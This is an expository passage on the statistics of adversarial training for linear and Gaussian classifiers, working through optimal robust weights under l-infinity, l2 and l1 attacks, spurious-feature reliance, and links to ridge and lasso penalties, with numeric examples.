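### The best robust classifier

For two equally likely Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same noise covariance matrix Σ, the best classifier without an adversary has weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the noise in different features is independent, Σ is diagonal and feature i gets the weight μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise in that feature. A feature's weight is large when its class means are far apart and small when it is noisy.

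Bhagoji and colleagues found the best classifier under attack. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, simplified their result to

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z)

where z is again the part of μ that the adversary erases, chosen within the budget ε to minimise (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z). The robust classifier is therefore the clean predictor for a different data set, in which the adversary has already moved the class means from ±μ to ±(μ − z).

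These weights minimise the error rate under attack. For Gaussian classes, adversarial training with logistic loss and unlimited data leads to the same classifier.

In one example, two features have independent noise. The core feature has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and the spurious feature has μ = 2 and σ = 2. In the bird photographs, the core feature might be a careful measurement of the bill, and the spurious feature might be the blueness of the whole background, which differs more between the classes but also varies more from picture to picture.

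The clean weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 2/4 = 0.5, so the spurious share is 0.25/16.25, or 1.5%. This share understates the spurious feature's importance, because the feature contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 of the average margin of 5. The clean predictor misclassifies 1.3% of unattacked examples.

### Why the formula holds

The proof first shows that no classifier can beat a certain error rate, and then that the formula's classifier reaches it.

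For any classifier, linear or not, and any permitted shift z, the adversary could subtract z from every example labelled +1 and add it to every example labelled −1. The classes would then be Gaussian with means ±(μ − z). The classifier's error under the worst attack is at least its error under this one, which is at least Q(α), the lowest error possible on the shifted classes. Here α = √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)), and Q(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The bound is highest when α is smallest, and the z in the formula minimizes α.

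At this z, no small permitted change brings the classes any closer. The slope of α² with respect to z is −2w, so w·z is at least as large as w·z′ for every other permitted shift z′. In other words, z is also the perturbation that moves the classifier's own prediction the most, and w·z = ε‖w‖*. Under attack, the average margin is therefore

w·μ − ε‖w‖* = w·(μ − z) = wᵀΣw

where the last step uses Σw = μ − z. The margin's standard deviation is √(wᵀΣw), so the average is √(wᵀΣw) = α standard deviations above zero. The error rate is Q(α), exactly the bound.

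Bhagoji and colleagues derived the result from a more general argument about pairs of examples. If the adversary can make an example of one class look identical to an example of the other by altering both, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The more of the two classes the adversary can match up, the higher the lowest achievable error. Finding the best matching is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. For Gaussian classes, the best matching shifts one class by −z and the other by z, then pairs the examples that land on the same point. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof of the general theorem.

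The shift z is the worst attack on the robust classifier, which may differ from the worst attack on the clean predictor. To make the theory tractable, Wang and colleagues attack the clean predictor once and fit a second classifier to the attacked data. In the two-feature example, this shortcut gives the exact robust weights for an ℓ∞ attack with a budget below 1, because the worst attack on either classifier shifts both features by ε. But an ℓ2 attack on the clean predictor shifts almost entirely the core feature, which has by far the larger weight. With ε = 0.89, the shortcut gives a spurious share of about 52%, compared with 20% at the true optimum. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, followed the same patterns as the shortcut in their experiments, but the size of an effect under ℓ2 may still differ considerably between the two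 procedures.

### ℓ∞: subtract the budget from every mean

When the noise is independent, the formula can be worked out feature by feature. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each feature separately, so the adversary moves every mean towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if the mean is smaller than that. For a positive mean, the weight becomes

wᵢ = (μᵢ − ε)/σᵢ² if μᵢ > ε, and 0 otherwise

Statisticians call this operation on the means soft-thresholding. Whether a feature keeps a nonzero weight depends only on its mean, so even a feature that has almost no noise and separates the classes well on clean data gets zero weight once ε reaches its mean.

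In the example, the core weight is 4(1 − ε) and the spurious weight is (2 − ε)/4. At ε = 0.5, the core weight has fallen by half and the spurious weight by a quarter, and the spurious feature's share of the squared weights is 3.4%. At ε = 0.9, the weights are 0.4 and 0.275, and the share is 32%. Most of the increase happens between ε = 0.9 and ε = 1, where the core weight reaches zero and the share reaches 100%.

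The threshold depends on how far apart the classes are. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* also considers a third class centred midway between the other two, assuming the noise has equal variance in every feature. Among classifiers that divide w·x into three consecutive ranges, the best robust one either ignores the middle class and subtracts ε from every mean, or keeps it and subtracts 2ε. Neighbouring classes are half as far apart as the two outer ones, so the same attack can remove the weight from features whose means are twice as large.

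### ℓ2: add a constant to every variance

The best ℓ2 attack points in the direction of the weights, so z = kw for some positive number k. Substituting this into w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) and solving for w gives

wᵢ = μᵢ/(σᵢ² + k)

The budget ε determines k through k‖w‖₂ = ε. As ε grows from zero to the length of μ, k grows from zero to infinity.

The classifier therefore weights every feature as if it had extra noise of variance k. This hardly affects a feature that is already noisy, but it can remove most of the weight of a very precise one. The weights are close to μᵢ/σᵢ² when k is small. When k is much larger than all the variances, they are nearly proportional to μᵢ, regardless of noise. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, also gives the weights for correlated noise, which are (Σ + kI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity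 matrix. Kumano shows that these weights minimise half the variance of the margin, minus its mean, plus (k/2)‖w‖₂², so k sets the strength of a penalty on squared weights.

In the example, k = 1 corresponds to ε = 0.89. The core weight falls from 4 to 1/1.25 = 0.8, while the spurious weight falls only from 0.5 to 2/5 = 0.4. The spurious share is then 20%, and it reaches 50% at ε = 1.32. As ε approaches √5 ≈ 2.24, the length of μ, the ratio of core to spurious weight approaches 1 to 2, so the spurious share approaches 80%. Unlike the ℓ∞ attack, the ℓ2 attack never removes a feature completely.

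### ℓ1: cap the largest weights

An ℓ1 adversary spends its budget on the feature with the largest weight, so the best classifier reduces that weight until it is level with the second largest. With a larger budget, the adversary attacks both features and the classifier lowers both weights together. The result for positive means is

wᵢ = the smaller of μᵢ/σᵢ² and c

where the cap c falls as the budget grows. Features below the cap keep their clean weights exactly, because the adversary leaves them alone. To bring a capped feature down to weight c, the adversary must move its mean by μᵢ − cσᵢ², and these amounts add up to ε.

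In the example, only the core feature is above the cap at first, so ε = 1 − c/4. At ε = 0.5, the core weight has fallen to 2 and the spurious weight is still 0.5. At ε = 0.875, the cap reaches 0.5 and the two weights are equal, so the spurious share is 50%. For larger ε, the weights fall together and the share stays at 50%, until the adversary can erase both features at ε = 3.

| Attack | ε | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share | Lowest error under attack |
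|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.375 | 3.4% | 10.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.275 | 32% | 27.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 30.9% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.05 | 0.47 | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| ℓ2 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 18.6% |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| ℓ1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 15.1% |

### What decides which feature gains

The spurious feature gains relative weight under all three norms, but for different reasons. Dividing one weight by the other shows what matters in each case:

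- Under ℓ∞, the ratio of two weights moves in favour of the feature with the larger mean, because subtracting the same amount from both takes a smaller fraction of it.
- Under ℓ2, the ratio moves in favour of the noisier feature, whatever the means, because the extra variance k changes its total variance by a smaller fraction.
- Under ℓ1, the ratio moves in favour of the feature with the smaller clean weight, until the two are level.

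The spurious feature in the example meets all three conditions because it has a larger mean, more noise and a smaller clean weight than the core feature. If its mean were slightly smaller than the core feature's, an ℓ2 attack would still shift weight towards it, but an ℓ∞ attack would shift weight away from it.

None of the three conditions depends on whether a feature is core. The clean predictor relies more on the core feature because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the spurious feature. But the adversary's budget is in the features' own units, and in those units the core feature's mean is half the spurious feature's.

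The shift hurts accuracy when the spurious correlation breaks. Suppose that in the test data the spurious feature has mean +2 or −2 with equal probability, whatever the label. Without an attack, the clean predictor's accuracy falls from 98.7% to 94.9%, while that of the robust classifier for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.9 falls from 94.8% to 67%. At a budget of 1, the robust classifier uses only the spurious feature, so its accuracy falls from 84% to 50%.

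### Equal budgets are not equally strong

The rows for ε = 0.5 compare attacks of different strengths. Any perturbation with an ℓ1 size of at most 0.5 also has ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of at most 0.5, so the ℓ∞ adversary can make every perturbation the other two can, as well as some they can't. It causes the highest error, 10.6%, although it raises the spurious share the least at this ε. The ℓ1 adversary perturbs only the core feature, while the ℓ∞ adversary also weakens the spurious one.

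The gap between the norms grows with the number of features d, because an ℓ∞ perturbation that moves every feature by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. Wang and colleagues therefore give the ℓ2 adversary a budget √d times as large as the ℓ∞ adversary's. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph with three brightness values per pixel, √d is 388.

This rescaling reverses the advantage. The ℓ2 limit now allows every permitted ℓ∞ perturbation, so the ℓ2 adversary is at least as strong. In the two-feature example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 0.71. The lowest error under attack is then 13.4% for ℓ2 and 10.6% for ℓ∞, with spurious shares of 10% and 3.4%, respectively.

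Another possible reference point is the budget at which the adversary can make the two classes identical. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that this happens when ε equals the attack norm of μ, because the adversary can then set z = μ. In the example, that budget is 2 for ℓ∞, 2.24 for ℓ2 and 3 for ℓ1.

One can also choose the budgets so that the lowest achievable error is the same for all three attacks. In the example, an error of 15.9% corresponds to budgets of 0.63 for ℓ∞, 0.80 for ℓ2 and 0.94 for ℓ1, which give spurious shares of 5%, 14% and 50%. The ℓ1 attack then shifts the most weight to the spurious feature, even though only the ℓ∞ attack can eventually push the share to 100%. Which norm increases spurious reliance most therefore depends on how the budgets are matched.

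### When the weights keep their proportions

Adversarial training does not always redistribute weight. Bhagoji and colleagues describe a case in which the attack norm matches the covariance of the data, so the size of a perturbation z is √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). The same classifier is then optimal at every attack budget. If the noise is independent across features, this norm divides the change in each feature by that feature's standard deviation and takes the ℓ2 norm of the results.

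In that case, the attack brings the classes together fastest by shrinking μ without changing its direction. This reduces all the weights by the same factor, so the spurious share stays the same. In the example, each class mean is √5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations from zero, counting both features together. A budget of 1 reduces this distance to 1.24 and raises the lowest possible error from 1.3% to 10.8%, but the spurious share remains 1.5%.

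Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that useful but non-robust features come from a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the geometry of the data. In the two-feature example, the same mismatch makes the classifier rely more on the spurious feature.

With the ℓ2 norm, adding k to every variance leaves the proportions of the weights unchanged whenever all features with a nonzero mean have the same variance, even if the other features' variances differ. Kumano extends this condition to correlated noise, where the direction of the weights stays the same if Σμ is a multiple of μ. Kumano studies linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the networks behind language models and infer a new classification task from examples in their input. If the condition holds, ordinary training makes a sufficiently deep linear transformer optimal under attack; otherwise, ordinary training falls short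 of the optimum no matter how much data is used.

Even with equal variances, an adversary can change the best classifier if one class is more common. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* studies this case for ℓ2 attacks. Without an attack, the best classifier has a constant threshold that favours the common class. Under attack, the weights keep their direction, but the threshold moves further towards the rare class. The attack brings the classes closer together, so an input gives less evidence about its label and the classifier relies more on how common each class is.

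One of its examples has a mean μ of length 1, noise of variance 1, a budget of 0.5 and a rare class that makes up 20% of the data. The clean classifier assigns an input to the rare class when μ·x exceeds 0.69, while the robust classifier requires 1.39. Without an attack, the clean classifier recognises 62% of the rare class and the robust classifier recognises 35%. The spurious share is the same for both, so it would not reveal this change.

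### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

The distance between the class means, relative to the noise, determines how hard an ordinary Gaussian problem is. Statisticians call it the signal-to-noise ratio, and it equals 2√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). Dan and colleagues define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio as the same distance after the adversary's best shift:

r = 2√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))

The lowest error under attack is Q(r/2). In the two-feature example, the ratio r is 4.47 without an adversary, 2.5 under the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, and 1 with ε = 1.

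Dan and colleagues use two problems to show why the ordinary ratio is not enough. Both have d features with independent noise of variance 1. In the first problem, every feature has mean 6/√d, so the signal is spread evenly. In the second, one feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean zero. The ordinary ratio is 12 in both problems, and the best classifier for each makes about one error in a billion.

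Suppose an ℓ∞ adversary can change each feature by up to 6/√d, which is 0.06 when d = 10,000. In the first problem, this is exactly enough to erase every feature, so the adversarial ratio is zero and no classifier does better than chance. In the second problem, the mean of the one useful feature falls only from 6 to 5.94, so the adversarial ratio is 11.88 and the best classifier makes about 1.4 errors per billion examples.

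An ℓ1 adversary with a budget of 6 reverses the result. It can erase the single strong feature in the second problem, but in the first, the same budget spread over 10,000 features lowers each feature's mean only from 0.06 to 0.0594, and the ratio is again 11.88. An ℓ2 adversary has the same effect on both problems, because both mean vectors have length 6 and the noise is the same in every direction.

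The adversarial ratio r also affects how well a classifier can be learned from a limited sample. Dan and colleagues estimate μ and Σ from n training examples, compute z from the estimates and apply the formula. The resulting error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by roughly e^(−r²/8) × d/n, ignoring factors that vary more slowly with r. They prove that no method can do substantially better across all problems with the same r. With noise of variance 1, a mean of length 6 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, r falls from 12 to 10. For the same number of examples, the excess error is then about e^5.5 ≈ 245 times as large as without an adversary.

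They also tested what happens when the shift is left out of training. Their simulation had 50 features with noise of variance 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The first feature had a mean above the budget, and the other 49 had means of exactly 0.1, so the best robust classifier uses only the first. Their estimator approached the lowest possible error as the sample grew to 12,800 examples. A simpler rule from earlier work, which uses the average of yx as the weights, levelled off at a higher error. With enough data, that rule becomes the clean predictor, which keeps some weight on all 49 features that the adversary can erase. If the first feature has mean 1.1, for example, the clean predictor's error under attack is 19.9% even with unlimited data, while the best robust classifier's is 15.9%.

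## Adversarial training compared with ordinary penalties on finite data

The Gaussian formulas assume known means and variances, which amounts to unlimited data. A finite sample also contains chance patterns, and the usual way to keep a model from fitting them is to include a penalty on the weights in the training loss. The dual norm in the worst-case loss acts like such a penalty, but its strength depends on how well the model fits the examples. In small samples, this dependence can change the trained classifier considerably.

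### Ridge and lasso

Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ(w₁² + … + w_d²). Lasso minimises the same error plus λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts usually choose it by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data with several values of λ and keeping the value that best predicts the rest.

When the features are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, ridge and lasso act on each weight separately. Ridge divides every clean weight by 1 + λ, so it keeps all the features. Lasso moves each clean weight towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero, so it drops weak features. With λ = 0.5, clean weights of 2 and 0.2 become 1.33 and 0.13 under ridge, but 1.75 and 0 under lasso.

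### A penalty that depends on the errors

Averaged over the training set, the worst-case squared error is

average squared error + 2ε‖w‖* × (average absolute error) + ε²‖w‖*²

For an ℓ∞ attack, ‖w‖* is the ℓ1 norm, so the middle term is a lasso penalty with λ equal to 2ε times the average absolute error. This λ falls as the fit improves, whereas in ordinary lasso it is fixed.

The two methods agree exactly when the average absolute error does not depend on w. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) show in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that this holds if the targets are nonnegative, every feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Each absolute error is then Y − w·x, and because w·x averages zero, the average absolute error is the average of Y for every such w. The remaining penalty grows with ‖w‖* and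 gives the same solution as lasso for some λ. The same argument connects ℓ2 attacks with ridge regression.

The example data set covers 442 diabetes patients, with ten features, such as age and blood pressure, and a measure of disease progression as the target. As the budget grows, the weights under ℓ∞ adversarial training follow almost the same paths as the lasso weights do when λ grows. The paths for ridge and ℓ2 adversarial training are also similar, except that a large enough ℓ2 budget makes every weight exactly zero, which ridge never does.

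In classification with hinge loss, the difference is easier to see. A support vector machine with a norm penalty minimises the first expression below, and adversarial training minimises the second:

average of max(0, 1 − margin) + λ‖w‖*

average of max(0, 1 − margin + ε‖w‖*)

In the second expression, an example whose margin is above 1 + ε‖w‖* contributes nothing to the gradient. If 30 out of 100 examples fall below that level, the attack makes a small increase in ‖w‖* raise the average loss by 0.3ε times the increase. In the first expression, the penalty rises by λ times the increase, however well the classifier fits.

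Suppose some w classifies every training example correctly even under attack. Doubling w then doubles every attacked margin, and a long enough w brings the loss to zero. In that case adversarial training affects the direction of w but doesn't limit its length, so researchers often also add an ordinary penalty.

### One budget for the whole training set

The support vector machine with a norm penalty does match one kind of adversarial training exactly. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary with a single budget c for the whole training set. The adversary may divide it among the examples in any way, as long as the sizes of all the perturbations add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the two classes in the training set, then for every w

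highest total hinge loss = total hinge loss without an attack + c‖w‖*

Moving an example by δ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖*‖δ‖, so the whole budget can raise the total by at most c‖w‖*. The adversary can reach this limit by using the entire budget on one misclassified example, which exists for every w because the classes are not separable. The hinge loss of that example is already positive, so it rises at the full rate.

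A separate budget for each example breaks the equivalence. Take three examples with margins 3, 0.5 and −0.5, and a single weight of 1:

| Margin | Loss without an attack | Shared budget of 0.6 | 0.2 for each example | 0.6 for each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The shared budget adds exactly 0.6 to the total loss. When each example gets its own 0.2, the first example's share adds nothing, because that example's loss stays at zero. The number of shares that add nothing changes with w, so no fixed multiple of ‖w‖* gives the right total.

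Giving each example the full 0.6 makes the adversary much stronger, because the perturbations across m training examples can then add up to mc instead of c. The resulting penalty can be up to m times as large. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative when the disturbances are more like neutral noise than a coordinated attack on every example.

The equivalence also fails if the classes are separable. A classifier may then have enough spare margin on every example to offset part of the attack, so the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With more features than examples, the classes are usually separable.

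Xu and colleagues also use the equivalence to explain why rescaling all features to the same variance before training often helps. In the original units, rescaling allows larger perturbations of the features that vary more. It can also change which feature gains weight in adversarial training. In the earlier two-feature example, training against an ℓ∞ attack shifts weight to the spurious feature, whose mean is twice the core feature's. Dividing each feature by its overall standard deviation makes the core mean 0.89 and the spurious mean 0.71, and training against the same kind of attack then shifts weight to the core feature.

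### Small budgets that leave no training error

When a data set has more features than examples, as is often the case in genetics, many weight vectors usually fit the training targets exactly. The one with the smallest dual norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge and lasso approach such solutions as λ shrinks to zero, while adversarial training gives the minimum-norm interpolator over a range of positive budgets.

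Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when ε is at most

1 / (n × the largest |αᵢ|)

Here n is the number of examples, and xᵢ and Yᵢ are the features and target of example i. The list α contains one number per example, chosen to maximise α₁Y₁ + … + α_nY_n while keeping the attack norm of α₁x₁ + … + α_nx_n at most 1. The result assumes that no example's features are a linear combination of the others'.

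A single training example shows why a range of budgets gives the same answer. Let x have length 1 and Y = 1, and let the attack norm be ℓ2. The best w is some multiple a of x, and its worst-case loss is (|1 − a| + εa)². For a between 0 and 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 − (1 − ε)a. If ε is below 1, this is smallest at a = 1, where the fit is exact. If ε is above 1, it increases with a, so the best weight is zero. Ridge would give a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ and equals 1 only when λ = 0.

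The jump occurs because the absolute error has a kink at zero. This kink lets adversarial training set training errors to exactly zero, just as the kink in the ℓ1 norm lets lasso set weights to exactly zero. In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted budget.

Below the threshold, increasing the training budget does not change the weights, and the model fits all the noise in its training targets. It is still somewhat robust, because an attack with budget ε adds at most ε‖w‖* to its root-mean-square error on new data, and no other exact fit has a smaller ‖w‖*. This protection depends on the interpolator minimizing the norm dual to the attack norm. If it has the smallest ℓ2 norm but the attack is ℓ∞, the corresponding bound grows with the square root of the number of features.

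### A default budget that needs no noise estimate

At the other extreme, a large enough budget makes every weight zero. For an ℓ∞ attack, Ribeiro and colleagues show that this happens when

ε ≥ (the largest absolute value of Σxⱼ Y over the features j) / Σ|Y|

where both sums run over the training examples. If the targets are labels of +1 and −1, the right-hand side is the largest average agreement between any feature and the label. The condition then matches the earlier rule of thumb for dropping a feature under an ℓ∞ attack, applied to all features at once.

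Multiplying every target by ten leaves this threshold unchanged but makes the λ at which lasso sets all its weights to zero ten times as large. This insensitivity to scale also makes it easier to choose a budget for adversarial training when the data are noisy. Suppose Y = w₀·x + e, where e is noise. The standard guarantee for lasso requires λ to exceed three times the largest |Σxⱼe|/n, which doubles if the noise doubles, so an analyst who does not know how noisy the data are cannot compute the required λ. The corresponding guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training requires ε to exceed three times the largest |Σxⱼe|/Σ|e|, which stays the same if the noise doubles because the numerator and denominator both double. The penalty in adversarial training still adapts to the noise, because its strength is proportional to the average absolute error.

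The square-root lasso has the same advantage. It minimises an ℓ1 penalty plus the square root of the average squared error. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as training against an adversary with one ℓ2 budget for each feature, shared across all examples.

In later work on solvers, Ribeiro and colleagues use this result to set a default budget. They repeatedly draw random noise e, compute the largest |Σxⱼe|/Σ|e| over the features j each time, and take the 95th percentile of these ratios as the budget. When the target is pure noise, this ratio is the threshold at which all weights become zero, so the default gives every feature zero weight in about 95% of data sets where the features are unrelated to the target. The guarantee above needs a budget three times the ratio, so support for the default comes partly from experiments.

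On the wheat data from the solver tests, adversarial training with the default budget reached an R² (the share of the variation in the target that the model predicts) of 0.35, compared with 0.38 for cross-validated lasso. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the interquartile ranges were 0.27 to 0.46 for adversarial training and 0.27 to 0.41 for lasso. The default budget had the advantage of needing no cross-validation.

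When Ribeiro and colleagues attacked the test data with a budget of 0.2, adversarial training had a higher R² than lasso on all seven regression data sets they tried. On the abalone data, adversarial training scored 0.18 and lasso scored −0.37, which is worse than always predicting the average. On the diamonds data, the scores were 0.64 and 0.61. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, because cross-validation chose λ for accuracy on unperturbed data.

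The 2023 guarantee bounds the prediction error at order √(log d / n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. Xie and Huo (2024) prove a faster rate of s log d / n in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* when only s of the true weights are nonzero. With four times as many examples, the first bound halves and the second falls to a quarter. No method can improve on the faster rate by more than a logarithmic factor across all problems with s nonzero weights.

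The result requires a budget of about 5.5 × √(log d / n), for features whose mean square is at most 1. For the wheat data this would be about 0.8, close to a typical feature's standard deviation. The constant in the bound is more than 30,000 times the squared length of the true weights, so the bound indicates how fast the error falls but not how large it is. The proof also assumes that no two features are near-duplicates. The guarantee weakens when a spurious feature closely tracks a core one, because the data then contain little information to distinguish them.

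### When adversarial training reduces robustness

A model can have a low worst-case loss on the training examples and a high one on new data. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) proves that with few examples, adversarial training can produce a linear classifier that makes more errors under attack than one from ordinary training.

In this model, the first feature is +r/2 or −r/2 and always has the sign of the label. The other d − 1 features are pure noise with standard deviation σ, and there are fewer training examples than noise features. The adversary may change only the first feature, by less than r/2, so the attack weakens the signal without reversing it. The classifier is the one that gradient descent on the worst-case logistic loss approaches. Among weight vectors of length 1, it has the largest minimum margin on the attacked training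 set.

Because there are more noise features than examples, some combination of them fits every training label by chance. Let γ be the largest minimum margin that the noise features can achieve on their own. If the classifier puts weight a on the signal and a total weight of length b on the noise features, its minimum margin under an attack with budget ε is

a(r/2 − ε) + bγ

With a² + b² = 1, this is largest when a and b are in the ratio r/2 − ε to γ. A larger training budget shrinks the signal's side of the ratio but not the noise side, so the classifier relies more on noise. On new data with a test budget ε′, its error rate is

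Q( (r/2 − ε)(r/2 − ε′) / (γσ) )

This increases with the training budget ε for every permitted test budget, including zero.

One of the simulations in the paper uses r = 12, 1,000 features and 50 examples. If σ = 1, γ is about 4.4, and the formula gives the following results for a budget of 4.5:

| Training | Share of squared weights on noise features | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
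|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 35% | almost zero | about 2% |
| Adversarial | about 90% | about 2% | about 30% |

The noise features are spurious in the plainest sense, since they predict the label in the training sample and nowhere else.

The result depends on the attack targeting the signal. Clarysse and colleagues extend the proof to small ℓ1 budgets, because the signal has the largest weight here and the whole ℓ1 attack therefore falls on it. An ℓ2 attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₂, which is the same for all weight vectors of length 1, so training against it does not change the classifier. An ℓ∞ attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, which is greater when the weight is spread over hundreds of noise features, so training against it shifts weight back to the signal.

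Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks. They made a new version of Waterbirds with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on randomly chosen backgrounds, and used networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Their adversary could brighten or darken the bird but not the background. With 20 training images, the error under attack rose steadily as the adversary was allowed larger changes during training. Fewer predictions changed under attack, but the error on unaltered images rose by more than this gain. With larger training sets, adversarial training gave lower error under attack than ordinary training. When the attack applied motion blur to the bird instead, adversarial training also hurt with 20 images but already helped with 50.

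Stopping training early did not remove the effect. Adversarial training against ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks did not produce it, and improved robustness even with few images. The harm therefore seems specific to attacks that concentrate on the object to be recognised. Clarysse and colleagues suggest avoiding such attacks in training when data are scarce, even if the model will face them later, but they leave this hypothesis for future work.

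### Which directions can be defended for free

Tanner and colleagues study a more general case in which the number of examples n and the number of features d are both large and the ratio n/d is fixed. The features are divided into blocks, each with its own variance, importance for the label and exposure to attack. A weighted ℓ2 norm limits the size of the adversary's perturbation, so the limit can allow larger perturbations in some directions than in others.

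The error under attack has two parts. Clean error covers the examples that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error covers those it gets right but an attack can push across the decision boundary.

The label depends on x only through w₀·x, with some noise, where w₀ is the vector of true weights. If the attack is strongest in directions orthogonal to w₀, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error without reducing accuracy, because those directions carry no information about the label and any weight on them comes from chance patterns in the sample. If the attack is strongest along w₀, defending against it also removes useful signal. The error under attack is then lowest at an intermediate training budget, which has to be found by cross-validation.

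This offers limited help with spurious features. In this model, a classifier can defend against perturbations along a direction without losing accuracy only if that direction is uninformative about the label in the training distribution. A background that matches the bird in 95% of the pictures is informative, so reducing the weight on it would lower accuracy as long as the correlation holds.

When the data has only one kind of feature, the choice of training budget matters less as n/d grows, and adversarial training eventually makes no difference. It still has an effect with abundant data if there are two kinds of features, one less robust than the other. In that case, protecting the less robust features more strongly raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error, and the sum of the two falls if the test budget is small enough. Protecting all features equally also worked well, because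 the same perturbation does more damage to a feature with a small margin.

Tanner and colleagues also tested whether a well-chosen ridge penalty could replace adversarial training. They added a ridge penalty to the worst-case loss and tuned its strength λ for the lowest clean error at each training budget. The results still depended on the training budget, so tuning λ cannot fully reproduce the attack's effect. For small budgets, they approximate this effect with two extra penalties whose strengths depend on the data, one on a norm of w and one on the square of that norm.

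### Choosing a penalty to add

If adversarial training and an ordinary penalty are not interchangeable, one can use both. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) work out which penalty to add. They assume independent, normally distributed features with equal variance and tune λ separately for each penalty.

An ℓ1 penalty gave a lower error under ℓ∞ attacks than an ℓ2 penalty when data were scarce and the attack budget was large. The ℓ1 norm is dual to the ℓ∞ norm, so the penalty directly limits how far the adversary can move a prediction. Most of the gain came from a lower boundary error, which approached zero as n/d became very small only with the ℓ1 penalty.

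Vilucchio and colleagues also tried penalties between ridge and lasso, of the form |w₁|^r + … + |w_d|^r. With as many examples as features, the best r moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the attack budget ε grew, so neither ridge nor lasso was best for intermediate budgets. For attacks limited by a weighted ℓ2 norm, the penalty based on the matching dual norm did best, and its advantage grew with the budget. They support these calculations with a general bound on the difference between training and test error under attack, which includes a term proportional to ε times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows.

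A follow-up, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2026) by Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, considers only consistent attacks, which are perturbations that do not change the true score w₀·x. This definition excludes the attacks of Clarysse and colleagues, which change the score but not its sign. A consistent attack can flip a prediction when |w·x| is at most ε times the dual-norm distance from w to the nearest multiple of w₀.

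For example, suppose w₀ = (1, 0), so that only the first feature is core, and the trained classifier has w = (3, 1). In the ℓ2 norm, the nearest multiple of w₀ is (3, 0), at a distance of 1. The norm of w is 3.16, so a consistent attack needs a budget 3.16 times as large as an unrestricted attack to flip the same prediction. The consistent attack relies entirely on the weight on the second feature, which has no role in the true rule.

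Vilucchio and colleagues again recommend a penalty on the dual norm ‖w‖*, because it is an upper bound on this distance. They also find that the error under consistent attacks falls faster with more data than the error under unrestricted attacks. However, a penalty can reduce the dual norm without reducing the distance, by shrinking the useful weight instead of the spurious one. For example, changing w from (3, 1) to (1, 1) cuts its length from 3.16 to 1.41 but leaves the distance at 1. The score for an input such as (1, 0) falls from 3 to 1, so a consistent attack can succeed with a third of the previous budget. The spurious share rises from 10% to 50%.

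## When a robust model takes up features the clean predictor ignores

A robust model can rely on spurious features even with unlimited training data, which leaves no chance patterns to fit. Moayeri and colleagues show this in the regression model whose worst-case loss has the closed form given earlier. The clean predictor there gives every spurious feature zero weight, but adversarial training can give those features weight, depending on the attack norm, the correlations and, for ℓ∞ attacks, the scale of the features.

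### The premises

The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. The target Y is a weighted sum of the core features plus independent noise. The true weights w₀ are therefore zero on every spurious feature.
2. The spurious features are correlated with the core features, and through them with Y. Once the core features are known, the spurious ones add no information about Y.
3. The two sets are disjoint, so each feature is either entirely core or entirely spurious.
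4. The features and the noise are normally distributed, and training minimises the expected loss, which amounts to having unlimited data.

Since the clean predictor is w₀, any weight that the robust predictor puts on a spurious feature must come from the attack.

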